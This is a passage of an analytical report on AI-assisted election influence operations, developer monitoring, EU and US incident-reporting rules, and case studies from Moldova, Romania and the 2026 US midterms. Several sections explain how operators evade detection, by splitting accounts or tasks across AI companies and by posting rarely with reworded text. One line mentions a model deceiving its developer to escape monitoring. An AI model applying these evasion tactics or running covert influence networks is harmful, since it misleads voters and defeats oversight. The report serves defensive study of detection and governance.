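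The privacy protection is also incomplete. Anthropic, which now calls the system Anthropic Insights, opened it to some outside researchers in a pilot in August 2026, and third-party auditors could not identify any users. But *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) found in tests on a local copy of the system that the aggregate summaries can still leak private information from individual conversations. The paper argues that the audit did not rule out such leaks, and that only formal mathematical guarantees of privacy would be enough. Tamkin and colleagues had thought such guarantees would be hard to apply to a system that produces written descriptions.

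The two methods work best in sequence. Pattern analysis can direct investigators to a suspicious cluster or confirm that an outside tip fits a wider trend. The developer can then read conversations only from accounts it has a specific reason to suspect. The developer would still need rules on who may open those conversations and how much evidence is required first, particularly when the accounts belong to a political party.

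### What OpenAI and the EU Code promise

OpenAI relies on monitoring to inform its risk assessments, notice when a released model needs stronger safeguards, and find incidents. Its tools include classifiers, automated detection, human review and investigations. It uses an internal response plan to determine whether an event counts as an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to tell. These measures cover much of the procedure needed in the consultancy's case.

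The framework gives very little detail about manipulation, even though OpenAI wants to address it mainly through monitoring. It contains no error rates, number of investigators or description of how OpenAI would look for linked accounts. More importantly, it doesn't specify any finding about manipulation that would lead OpenAI to restrict or withdraw a model. Because the framework has no manipulation tier, OpenAI's investigators could uncover ten campaigns and ban every account involved without establishing whether the model had become too dangerous.

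After releasing a model, OpenAI will update its report on the model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the risk no longer holds. It will decide at least every six months whether its most capable models need such an update, and it may run lighter tests when a model's risk profile seems to have changed. An investigation that revealed an unexpectedly persuasive campaign could lead to an updated report or lighter tests, but only if OpenAI treats the findings as evidence about the model as well as the customer.

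Under the EU's *Code of Practice*, monitoring a model after release can lead to more testing. Measure 3.5 requires companies that sign the safety chapter to monitor each released model for information on whether its risks are still acceptable and whether their report to the AI Office needs updating. They must also make their best efforts to gather information that helps forecast when future models will reach higher risk tiers. Under Measure 1.2, a company may have to broaden its assessment or repeat the whole process, including model evaluations, because of what it finds.

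The Code lists examples of monitoring methods that companies should take into account. Those most relevant to influence operations are providing anonymous reporting channels, watching public forums and social media for patterns of use, analyzing logs in ways that preserve privacy, and collecting information about breaches of usage rules and any resulting incidents. Companies do not have to use every method, and the Code sets no minimum for how much of a model's use they must examine.

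The Code requires signatories that run their own products on their models to monitor the models within those products, but it has no equivalent sentence about products that other businesses build. A signatory would have to monitor its own chatbot, but its duties are less clear when a political party's canvassing app sends requests to the same model. The developer can usually see those requests, but not who the voters are or what the app's operator has promised them.

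Measure 3.5 also requires companies to give "an adequate number" of independent outside evaluators free access to the most capable released version of a model, to its written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Models that are about as safe as ones already assessed are exempt. Companies must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators and may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission. They must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on matters such as user data and public safety. They normally cannot delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days.

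These rights are useful to anyone who wants to measure manipulation. An outside group could repeat Google DeepMind's experiments with a model that has few safeguards and publish the results even if the company objected. The possible delay of 30 business days matters in elections because it is about six weeks, longer than many official campaigns.

The evaluators get access to the model but not to records of how people use it. They can test whether the model will pose as a retired nurse and how well it persuades volunteers, but not whether the developer missed an operation last month or its investigators ignored a flagged account. This part of the Code therefore mostly lets outsiders check the developer's testing rather than its monitoring, which may be the main safeguard against manipulation.

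The AI Office and the Code's signatories discussed usage data as a complement to evaluations before release at their meeting on 17 July 2026, but this does not seem to have closed the gap. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the office presented ways to use such data in monitoring. It mentions no agreement on which data companies should collect or whether they should share any with the office.

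### Whether an influence operation is a reportable incident

Governments could also learn about operations through developers' duty to report serious incidents. Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report relevant information about serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The European Commission issued a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. California and New York also have reporting laws.

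| | Deadline for a first report | Would the consultancy's campaign qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 15 for infringements of fundamental-rights law | Possibly, if it broke such a law on a large scale |
| California | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | No |
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | No |

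The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A manipulated election isn't on the list, and the most plausible ground for counting it as a serious incident is the infringement of fundamental rights obligations.

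The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets that route narrowly. Only infringements that significantly interfere, on a large scale, with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights should be reportable, and the examples all concern discrimination, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity. The draft names the functioning of democratic institutions as a collective interest that an infringement can harm, but such harm can only shorten the reporting deadline for an event that already counts as a serious incident. The draft covers high-risk systems and expressly excludes general-purpose models, so it can guide reporting for those models by analogy at most.

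The consultancy contacted 1.2 million voters and used what they had posted about their families to put pressure on them. If it unlawfully processed their political opinions or health information, it committed a large-scale breach of data protection law, which protects a Charter right. This is a better argument for reporting the campaign than the right to vote, because the Charter's voting rights cover European Parliament and municipal elections but not national ones. The developer might therefore have to report the campaign for its handling of personal data rather than for its attempt to change who governs the country.

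A developer that did not want to report could argue that there was no incident. The draft guidance describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance, and a model that writes the posts a customer requests is working normally. But the draft also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, and OpenAI can hardly call influence operations unforeseeable when its own framework lists them as a risk. The developer would have a stronger argument if the campaign were smaller, because a few hundred misleading posts that almost nobody read would not interfere with people's rights on a large scale.

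The duty on high-risk systems will cover some election products directly. It starts on 2 December 2027, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. A company that supplies a political party with a chatbot for winning votes would then have to report serious incidents to national authorities.

The American laws are clearer. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires reports of "critical safety incidents". One kind is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded its developer's or user's control; or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Other kinds are injury or death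 after someone steals or tampers with a model, injury or death after a developer loses control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring.

These definitions do not include election interference. Suppose an AI campaign convinced people that officials had rigged a count, and 60 of them died in the riots that followed. In the EU, the developer would probably have to report within ten days of learning that its model had contributed, because people had died. In California, it would have no such duty despite the deaths, because spreading a false story about an election is not one of the listed kinds of conduct.

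New York's definitions are almost identical to California's. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, which applies only to incidents the law covers and begins once a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

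OpenAI voluntarily publishes reports on influence operations it finds. Its framework also commits it to consider whether outside contact is "advisable" when no law requires a report. But the company decides which cases to publish and when. Even a duty to report might not help voters in time. If a developer discovered the consultancy's campaign ten days before an election and the EU's 15-day limit applied, the developer could send its first report as late as five days after the vote.

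## What investigations have found in real elections

Much of what the public knows about AI in election campaigns comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe operations they have found and banned. Tisler (2026), in *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence*, says these reports give a glimpse of how foreign adversaries are changing their tactics. The reports are selective, because companies choose which cases to publish.

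Most of the operations in these reports reached very few people. The exceptions usually got their material into real news outlets or worked through broadcasters that already had an audience.

### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI and Anthropic compare operations using the Breakout Scale, which the researcher Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. The scale grades an operation by how far its material spreads beyond the accounts that first posted it. Nimmo is now principal investigator at OpenAI, according to CyberScoop, so the company probably applies the scale as he intended.

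| Category | How far the material spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Batches of 50 tweets that praised a Kenyan minister |
| 2 | Several platforms, or several communities on one, but not both | About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency |
| 3 | Several platforms, with some real communities on them | A Russian campaign that promoted a supposed research institute |
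| 4 | Mainstream media | Articles that an Iranian group published under false names |
| 5 | A celebrity or politician responds to it or repeats it | A fake order to schools in Peru |
| 6 | A policy change, violence or other concrete action | None in either company's latest reports |

Operations near the boundary between two categories are hard to classify. OpenAI put the research institute at the low end of Category 3 because its social media posts got few views, while its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

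The highest ratings have risen. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reports that none of the first five operations OpenAI exposed scored above 2. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* rated a Chinese operation 4 because it had placed articles on widely read Latin American news sites, perhaps by paying for the space.

The first 5 went to a Russian operation that OpenAI exposed on 8 October 2026 in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. OpenAI called it "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, an invented woman who appeared to run a research centre in Latin America. The centre hired real researchers, who published more than 60 articles without knowing that they worked for people in Russia, according to Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (2026).

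The high rating came from a separate stunt. The operators told their superiors that in May they had posed as education officials in Lima and instructed schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet reported that one school held such an event. A Polish news story about it then prompted a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest banning entry for people who professed support for Bandera.

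An email that only a few schools saw would rate no higher than 1. The news stories raised the operation's rating to 4, and the politician's response raised it to 5. If Poland had changed its entry rules because of the story, the rating would have reached 6.

AI contributed little to this success. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports on their work for their bosses, and in some reports they took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Anyone could have written the email to the schools without a model. A high rating therefore means that a story spread, but not that AI helped it spread or that anyone changed their mind. The Peruvian stunt doesn't seem to have targeted an election either, although some of the group's other work targeted politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

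AI probably mattered more in an Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed the same day. Its operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the war between the United States and Iran, and pitched them to editors. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that about a dozen outlets ran nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had made the writing authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that an Iranian group would have found this much harder a few years ago.

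The same Iranian accounts also generated batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone read. OpenAI rated the articles 4 and the comments 2, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The articles did better because editors gave them an audience. The quality of the model can't explain the difference, since the operators used ChatGPT for both.

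### Influence as a commercial service

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a business that sold political influence to several clients at once and used Claude to manage more than a hundred fake social media accounts. Claude wrote comments and decided when each account should comment, like or share, based on the client's political aims. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but no post went viral. The operator seems to have preferred steady, moderate-sounding engagement to viral posts that might attract attention. Anthropic used classifiers and software that analyses patterns across conversations to find the operator's Claude accounts, and banned them.

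A year later, similar businesses were larger but not obviously more successful. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence operations, two of them run by ordinary technology or advertising firms. One was LKM Company, a French advertising agency with about 70 fake local news sites, an X account for each, and more than 250 other accounts that posted comments. The agency used Claude to rewrite real news stories with a political slant, sometimes in opposite directions for different audiences. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of the articles drew little visible response.

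This network had at least eleven weeks to find readers and mostly failed. Its sites were already publishing almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within minutes of each other on 11 September 2025, and Anthropic's report covers operations that the company disrupted from December onwards. These dates cast doubt on Anthropic's statement that it stopped the network early, before it could build an audience.

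The other firm, based in Istanbul, sold a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections. It used Claude to help build a system that profiled voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies from census data and millions of voter records, and managed about a thousand fake X accounts. Anthropic rated it 2. The firm's dashboard showed millions of views or likes for one official's account, but the platform also generated artificial views, and Anthropic could not verify the numbers. People who sell influence and operatives who report to a boss both have reason to exaggerate their results.

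### Moldova's 2025 election

In Moldova's parliamentary election on 28 September 2025, President Maia Sandu's pro-European party faced opponents who mostly wanted closer relations with Russia. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to turn local news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. Anthropic reports that some included fabricated claims about Sandu. Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and the Russian news agency RIA Novosti published the material, and other outlets repeated it, so a single invented story appeared to have several independent sources.

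An existing newsroom used Claude for the kind of work a junior editor does. One Telegram post that matched Claude's output had about 2,000 views. Anthropic could not work out how much of the outlets' total output came from Claude, so it's hard to say what they would have published without it.

Anthropic banned the former editor's account in December 2025 at the earliest, at least two months after the vote.

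Journalists were quicker to expose a separate network. A BBC reporter joined it undercover and found that organisers offered people about $170 a month to post against Sandu's party and taught them to use ChatGPT. The BBC linked the network to at least 90 TikTok accounts with more than 23 million views since January, in a country of 2.4 million people. It published its findings a week before the election, in which Sandu's party kept its majority.

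The videos had 23 million views, far more than 2,000, but that count doesn't show how many Moldovan voters watched them. It also doesn't show what ChatGPT added when the organisers were already paying real people to post.

### The 2026 US midterms

Foreign governments tried to influence the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. In June, OpenAI reported two campaigns that originated in China, including one whose operators posed as Americans opposed to new data centres. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI rated the campaigns 1 and 2. By September, US intelligence agencies had concluded that Russia was running new online operations that included AI-generated disinformation, according to NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026), which summarises reporting by The New York Times.

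The best-documented case is a video that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. The video was probably AI-generated and appeared on 20 October, the day after early voting began. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that had posted it. *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the analysis firm Graphika and other researchers traced the video to Storm-1516, Microsoft's name for a Russian group that had made a similar accusation against Tim Walz in 2024.

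The morning after the suspension, NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, asked several chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim, as did the AI summaries in Google's search results, which cited pages that didn't mention it. Few reliable articles about the video existed yet, so the models had little material that contradicted the claim. The Russian group may not have planned this, but it would be useful to any propagandist, because a voter who distrusts a stranger's post may believe the same claim from a chatbot.

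The Breakout Scale has no category for this kind of spread, because a chatbot's answer is neither a news story nor a politician's speech. Only the user and the company can see the answer, so Google and Microsoft could count how many people received the false one, but outsiders can't.

Other fakes showed celebrities telling Americans not to vote for Democrats. Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes blamed Russia for a campaign to discredit candidates, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026). Both sit on intelligence committees and have access to secret briefings, but as Democrats they also had a political interest in the subject. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) reports that independent researchers reached similar conclusions about Russia's efforts.

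*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) describes Talarico as one of the most deepfaked candidates of the election. He won, and Republicans lost heavily across the country. The article also reports that campaigns openly ran AI-generated advertisements, which Republican strategists said they were still learning to use.

Talarico might have won by more without the video, but its effect was probably tiny. If one viewer in ten was a Texan who had not yet voted, and one in 100 of those switched from Talarico to his opponent, 850 votes would have switched and his lead would have shrunk by 1,700. About 8 million people voted in the state's previous midterm.

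Experts interviewed for CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) suggested that the real harm may be deeper divisions and lower trust. That is plausible, but Americans had many other reasons to distrust one another in 2026, so it would be extremely difficult to isolate the effect of a few fake videos.

### Romania's annulled presidential vote

People often cite Romania as the country where AI overturned an election. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had very little support in most polls, won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23% of the vote. The Constitutional Court annulled the result on 6 December.

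The published evidence is strongest on coordinated accounts and money. Two days before the ruling, the president declassified documents in which Romanian intelligence services described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became highly active in the last two weeks of the campaign. Nearly 800 of these accounts were created in 2016 and had done little before those two weeks. The services also reported that one supporter had paid about $381,000 to TikTok users who promoted Georgescu, while Georgescu declared no campaign spending.

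The declassified documents described similarities with Russian operations elsewhere but did not prove who had run the campaign. Part of the explanation was domestic. The Romanian news site Snoop reported that tax investigators had traced the funding of one influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party. The party had its own candidate, but the influencer campaign ended up helping Georgescu.

There is much less evidence about the use of AI. The court's ruling referred to the hidden use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence, but the declassified documents did not show that language models wrote the posts or ran the accounts. The judges may partly have meant TikTok's recommendation algorithm, which is AI in a broad sense but has little to do with chatbots or deepfakes. Simple software can post copied comments from thousands of accounts, and the influencers could record their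 own videos without AI.

The Romanian case therefore supports the claim that covert coordination can help an obscure candidate, but it adds very little to what is known about language models. Even the claim about coordination needs caution, because many Romanians were angry with the established parties and may have voted for Georgescu for that reason. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, later warned that courts should not annul elections based on classified intelligence alone.

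### Counts of AI content across elections

Single cases can't show how common AI content is. The most thorough counts date from 2024. Many expected that year's US presidential vote to be the "first AI election", according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026).

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found 16 cases of viral AI-generated content during the 2024 British general election and 11 during that year's French and European Parliament elections combined. They found no evidence that any of it changed a result. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during major elections in 2024.

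In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world. Half were not meant to deceive. For example, a candidate might use AI to translate a speech. For the other half, they estimated that similar material would generally have been cheap to make without AI. They argue that people share political falsehoods because they want to believe them, and that AI does little to increase demand for such falsehoods.

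The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body, found AI use in about 80% of the 50 national elections of 2024 that it studied. This is compatible with the other results because few examples spread widely.

All these counts miss AI-written text that looks like ordinary writing. A fabricated video of a president attracts fact-checkers, but a message from a fake neighbour about hospital waiting times probably won't, and one sent privately almost never will. Models have also improved greatly since 2024. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports on a meeting of researchers held days before the midterms and concludes that fundamental questions about AI's effectiveness remain open.

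### Who found the operations

Anthropic's 2026 report is unusually useful here because it gives the origin of each investigation:

| Who ran the operation, according to Anthropic | Main target | Category | What started the investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Russian operative in Bangui | Central African Republic | 4 | Tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project |
| LKM Company, France | Several countries, including the US and Brazil | 2 | Anthropic's work on influence operations in the region |
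| A technology firm in Istanbul | Malaysia | 2 | Anthropic's detection systems |
| Staff and contractors of Russian state media | Moldova, Latin America, Africa | Not rated | Anthropic's detection systems |
| Three Iranian propaganda bodies | Iran and other countries | 3 | Anthropic's investigators |
| One person who supported the Awami League party | Rural Bangladesh | 3 | Anthropic's investigators |
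| People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | Iranians at home and abroad | 2 | Anthropic's investigators |
| One person in Kenya | Kenya | 1 | Tip from OpenAI |
| A person linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | The UN, European politicians | 3 | Anthropic's investigators |

Seven of the nine cases began with Anthropic's own monitoring and two with outside tips. The commercial service from 2025 was also found through a developer's monitoring. Three other cases began with people outside the AI companies: the Talarico video, the Moldovan TikTok network and the Romanian accounts. In total, developers found eight of the 13 cases through their own monitoring, and others found five.

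Developers write the threat reports, so their own discoveries will always make up most of a count like this. The cases outsiders found are more informative. The Moldovan and Romanian networks and the Talarico video had some of the largest audiences in the set. The operation in the Central African Republic, the highest-rated of Anthropic's nine, broadcast its material daily on a local FM radio station.

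The tip about that operation came from All Eyes on Wagner. In July 2026, Lautman reports, the group found subscription invoices showing that Politology, a Russian influence organisation with roots in the Wagner mercenary group, had been paying for ChatGPT and Claude. An AI company can see that a customer has paid, but it may not know that the name on the invoice belongs to a propagandist.

### Whether successful operations go unseen

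The small impact of most known operations could mean that the threat is modest, or that investigators mainly catch the failures.

Several facts support the modest reading. LKM's network did not find an audience, although it had months to do so. A determined Russian effort to influence the midterms had no visible effect on the result. A public campaign also becomes easier to notice as it succeeds, since a video with a million views will reach journalists and the candidate it attacks. In Romania, the size of Georgescu's success prompted people to investigate.

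The case for hidden successes is weaker but can't be dismissed. The Iranian articles appeared for about fifteen months before OpenAI exposed the people behind them, and a more careful group might have lasted longer. Groups that use open-weight models never appear in a developer's records. In the United States, outsiders may also have become less able to help. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry had weakened before the midterms.

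A hidden operation can shift only so many votes before it attracts attention. Final polls in national elections often miss by two or three points, so a half-point gain won't attract investigators, but an unexpected 15-point gain will. An operation that stays hidden could therefore decide only a close election, though the group behind it can wait for one.

The modest reading better fits the evidence on campaigns that rely on public posts. There is almost no evidence either way about private conversations with voters or officials, because hardly anyone outside the AI and messaging companies can see them.

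Researchers could test the two readings by comparing lists of operations that different investigators found independently. For example, a developer might find 20 operations that used its model while outside researchers find 15, with 12 on both lists. The developer would then have found 80% of the operations on the outsiders' list. If it found the same share of all operations, the total would be about 25, of which the two groups together would have found 23. If only three operations were on both lists, the same calculation would give a total of 100, with 68 still undetected.

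This method assumes that the two lists are independent and that every operation is about equally easy to find. The estimate would have to exclude cases that began with a tip, because a tip automatically puts an operation on both lists. If both groups mostly catch careless operators, the overlap will be too large and the estimate of hidden operations too low.

Using leaked files would avoid part of that problem, since they can expose careful operators as well as careless ones. In February 2026, Forbidden Stories and other news organisations used leaked documents to identify more than 60 operatives in Politology's network. AI companies could check the projects in such files against their own records to see how many they had detected, and whether the ones they missed reached more people than the ones they caught.

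Neither method would find a campaign that left no files and worked only through private messages. Researchers would need a large, random sample of voters who agreed to share their messages and chatbot conversations during an election campaign. They could count how many of these voters covert accounts had contacted, and check whether those voters changed their minds more often than similar voters who had no such contact.

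## Judging whether monitoring after release is enough

OpenAI's case for monitoring takes up one sentence of its *Frontier Governance Framework*. When OpenAI repeats the sentence later, it softens "are best addressed" to "may be best addressed". It never gives its reasoning, but the most plausible version runs like this:

1. The harm an influence operation does depends on who runs it, how they distribute the material and what else voters hear.
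2. Tests before release don't capture these things.
3. Monitoring after release does.
4. Developers should therefore put their effort into monitoring instead of testing.

### Where the argument breaks down

The claim about harm is mostly right for public campaigns, where the number of people who engage usually matters more than the model's persuasiveness. It is weaker when the model already has someone's attention, as with an official who consults a chatbot every day. OpenAI allows for such cases by referring only to "many" manipulation risks, but its framework has no tier for the rest either.

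Most existing tests pair one model with one volunteer, but before release a developer could also test how well a model runs a network of accounts. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, put 50 AI agents on a simulated social media platform and told ten of them to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. In one version the ten knew only their goal. In another they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they met regularly to agree on a strategy. Telling the agents who their teammates were produced almost as much coordination as having them meet, so an operator might need to do very little to organise such a network.

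*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that can hold up to 100,000 agents. It runs each campaign with and without the operators' accounts and measures how much further the simulated public moves towards the campaign's goal with them. Olejnik and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't estimate the effect on real voters. But such a simulation could show that a new model needs less supervision than the last one to run a campaign. A developer that relied on monitoring would find that out only after someone had used the model to run a campaign.

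Monitoring captures things that no experiment could. OpenAI's investigators read Russian operatives' reports to their bosses and learned of campaigns that, according to NPR, had not previously been attributed to Russia. But they could see the reports only because the operatives used ChatGPT.

Even if the claims about harm, tests and monitoring were all true, it wouldn't follow that a developer should stop testing. A test can show what somebody could do with a model before any customer has done it and monitoring has picked it up. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI learned from tests, before releasing Astra, that the model might have critical hacking abilities. A developer that only monitors for manipulation would get no such warning about an unusually persuasive model, and might first learn of the danger from a campaign that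 had already worked.

Testing before release probably doesn't take enough money away from monitoring to justify relying on monitoring alone. A test that can detect a rise from 45% to 50% in the share of opponents a model wins over needs about 6,200 volunteers across two models. At the $2.39 to $3.68 per conversation that Chen and colleagues paid, it would cost between $15,000 and $23,000. Staff time and ethical review would add to that, but the total would still be tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

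The EU *Code of Practice* treats testing before release and monitoring after it as parts of one process, in which companies evaluate a model while monitoring those already on the market. OpenAI draws a stronger conclusion than its argument supports. The argument supports only the claim that, for public campaigns that use a hosted model, hiring another investigator may prevent more harm than running another experiment. That is a reason to spend more on monitoring, but not to stop running experiments.

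### What a developer cannot see

| What the developer misses | Who could see it | Access they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns that use open-weight models | Social media platforms; outside researchers | Account and posting data from several platforms |
| Campaigns split across several AI companies | The companies, if they work together | A way to compare suspicious accounts without exchanging customer lists |
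| Material that has already spread | Platforms; researchers; other chatbot companies | View counts, copies of removed posts, and counts of chatbot answers that repeat the claim |
| Lawful one-sided persuasion | Users who donate their conversations; researchers | Chat histories and the operator's hidden instructions |
| A slant that the developer introduced | Researchers; regulators | The public version of the chatbot; for regulators, also its instructions and training records |
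| Campaigns that end before the investigation does | Platforms; election authorities | A warning before the developer has identified the client |

Splitting a campaign across several companies is an easy way to reduce the chance of detection. Suppose a company investigates any group of linked accounts once four of them have been flagged. It will detect an operation with 50 accounts more than 99% of the time, even if its classifier flags only one in five of them. If a consultancy divides those accounts equally among five such companies, each company has about a 12% chance of reaching four flags, and there is about a 47% chance that at least one of them will.

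The companies could get back to 99% by pooling their flags, as long as they could tell which accounts belonged together. They might compare scrambled payment details, for example, so that none had to reveal its customers. AI companies already pass on some tips, but only after one of them has noticed something. A consultancy could also split the work between companies, using one model to write the posts, another to translate them and a third to summarise the replies. Each company might then see only ordinary office work.

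Once material has spread, a different company's logs may help correct it. For example, Google's and Microsoft's chatbots repeated the false claim about James Talarico, so those companies could show a correction to the people who received it. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that chatbots should also tell users when little information is available about a new claim.

Lawful one-sided persuasion is harder to deal with because the developer may see the conversation but have no reason to intervene. Researchers could ask voters to donate their chat histories, which would show what a party's chatbot tells people. But if 1% of voters had used it, a sample of 2,000 donors would include only about 20 of its users. Donated data is therefore better for finding widespread influence than a campaign aimed at a few thousand people. Voters who agree to share their chats may also differ from those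 who don't.

### Finding agent networks without the developer's logs

When a campaign runs on an open-weight model, investigators have to rely on the campaign's posts. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested how well that works. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered conflicts in the Middle East, then added invented campaigns to their copy of the data without posting anything on Telegram. Each campaign had five to 20 channels, which published ordinary posts as cover.

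A detector that looked for identical text found every copy-and-paste campaign but did no better than guessing once a language model had reworded each post. A detector that looked for simultaneous posting failed when the posts were spread over six hours. Comparing the meaning of posts worked much better, finding every campaign in which each channel pushed the message four times a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

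The quiet campaigns mostly escaped detection. When each channel pushed a vague claim only once a day, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one that belonged to the campaign. Posting less also means reaching fewer people, but an operator with AI agents could make up for that by running four times as many accounts.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also put campaigns into a simulated Telegram in which AI agents played all the ordinary channels. Every detector failed there, largely because the simulated channels were far more alike than real ones (about 40 times more, by one measure). Schroeder and colleagues recommend stress-testing detectors in simulations, but this result suggests that developers should check how varied the simulated public is before trusting such a test. It also suggests that detection on real platforms could get harder as more people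 use AI to write their posts.

Platforms can examine how people created accounts and which devices they use, as well as the text they post. Outside researchers usually can't, and Olejnik and colleagues point out that these researchers often lack the data to follow a campaign from one platform to another. Even a platform may struggle with what Olejnik and colleagues call "cyborg propaganda", in which real people post AI-written messages planned by someone else. Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, charities and international bodies that would pool evidence and publish verified reports. Such a network could connect activity that looks minor on each platform, but only if the platforms share enough data with it.

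### When the developer supplies the slant

A developer can't be expected to investigate itself, and this has already been a problem in practice. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The Decoder reports that an employee had changed the system prompt without authorisation. In July, Fortune (2025) reported that users had noticed Grok's answers moving to the right after xAI changed the prompt again. According to The Decoder's summary of tests by The New York Times, Grok's answer on the number of genders changed from "potentially infinite" to two within three days.

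The same tests included a version of Grok for businesses that runs without xAI's editorial instructions, and it gave much more neutral answers to the same political questions. The comparison separates the effect of the instructions from that of the model's training. Auditors therefore have to test the product that voters use, since a test of the business version would have missed the slant.

Whether a chatbot's slant changes opinions depends largely on whether users raise the subject. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it. This shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and more than half of the shift remained three weeks later. The initial shift was about five times the effect of their later, longer experiment, an eight-week test of covert arguments about universal basic income. The topics differed, so the comparison is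 rough, but auditors should probably concentrate on questions that voters already ask.

Several groups have shown how outsiders can do this. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models before Sweden's election in September 2026. It combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks and three ways of framing the request, collected 148,302 responses, and found no clear preference for any party. The Social Democrats' positions were closest to those of all six models, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant. Grok differed most from the other models on migration, crime and gender.

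Other methods give less reassuring results. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when asked directly whom to vote for. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study in which more than 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 models. On 18 of 30 political questions, they perceived nearly all the models as left-leaning. These findings don't necessarily conflict with the Swedish ones, because a model can write balanced essays and still name a party when someone insists on an answer. There is also no agreed definition of a neutral answer to measure the models against.

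An auditor can avoid much of that problem by looking for sudden changes in a model's answers. During the 2024 US campaign, researchers at MIT put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost every day, according to Fortune (2025). If one model's answers on migration shifted in a single week while the others stayed the same, an auditor could ask its developer what had changed without having to decide which answer was correct.

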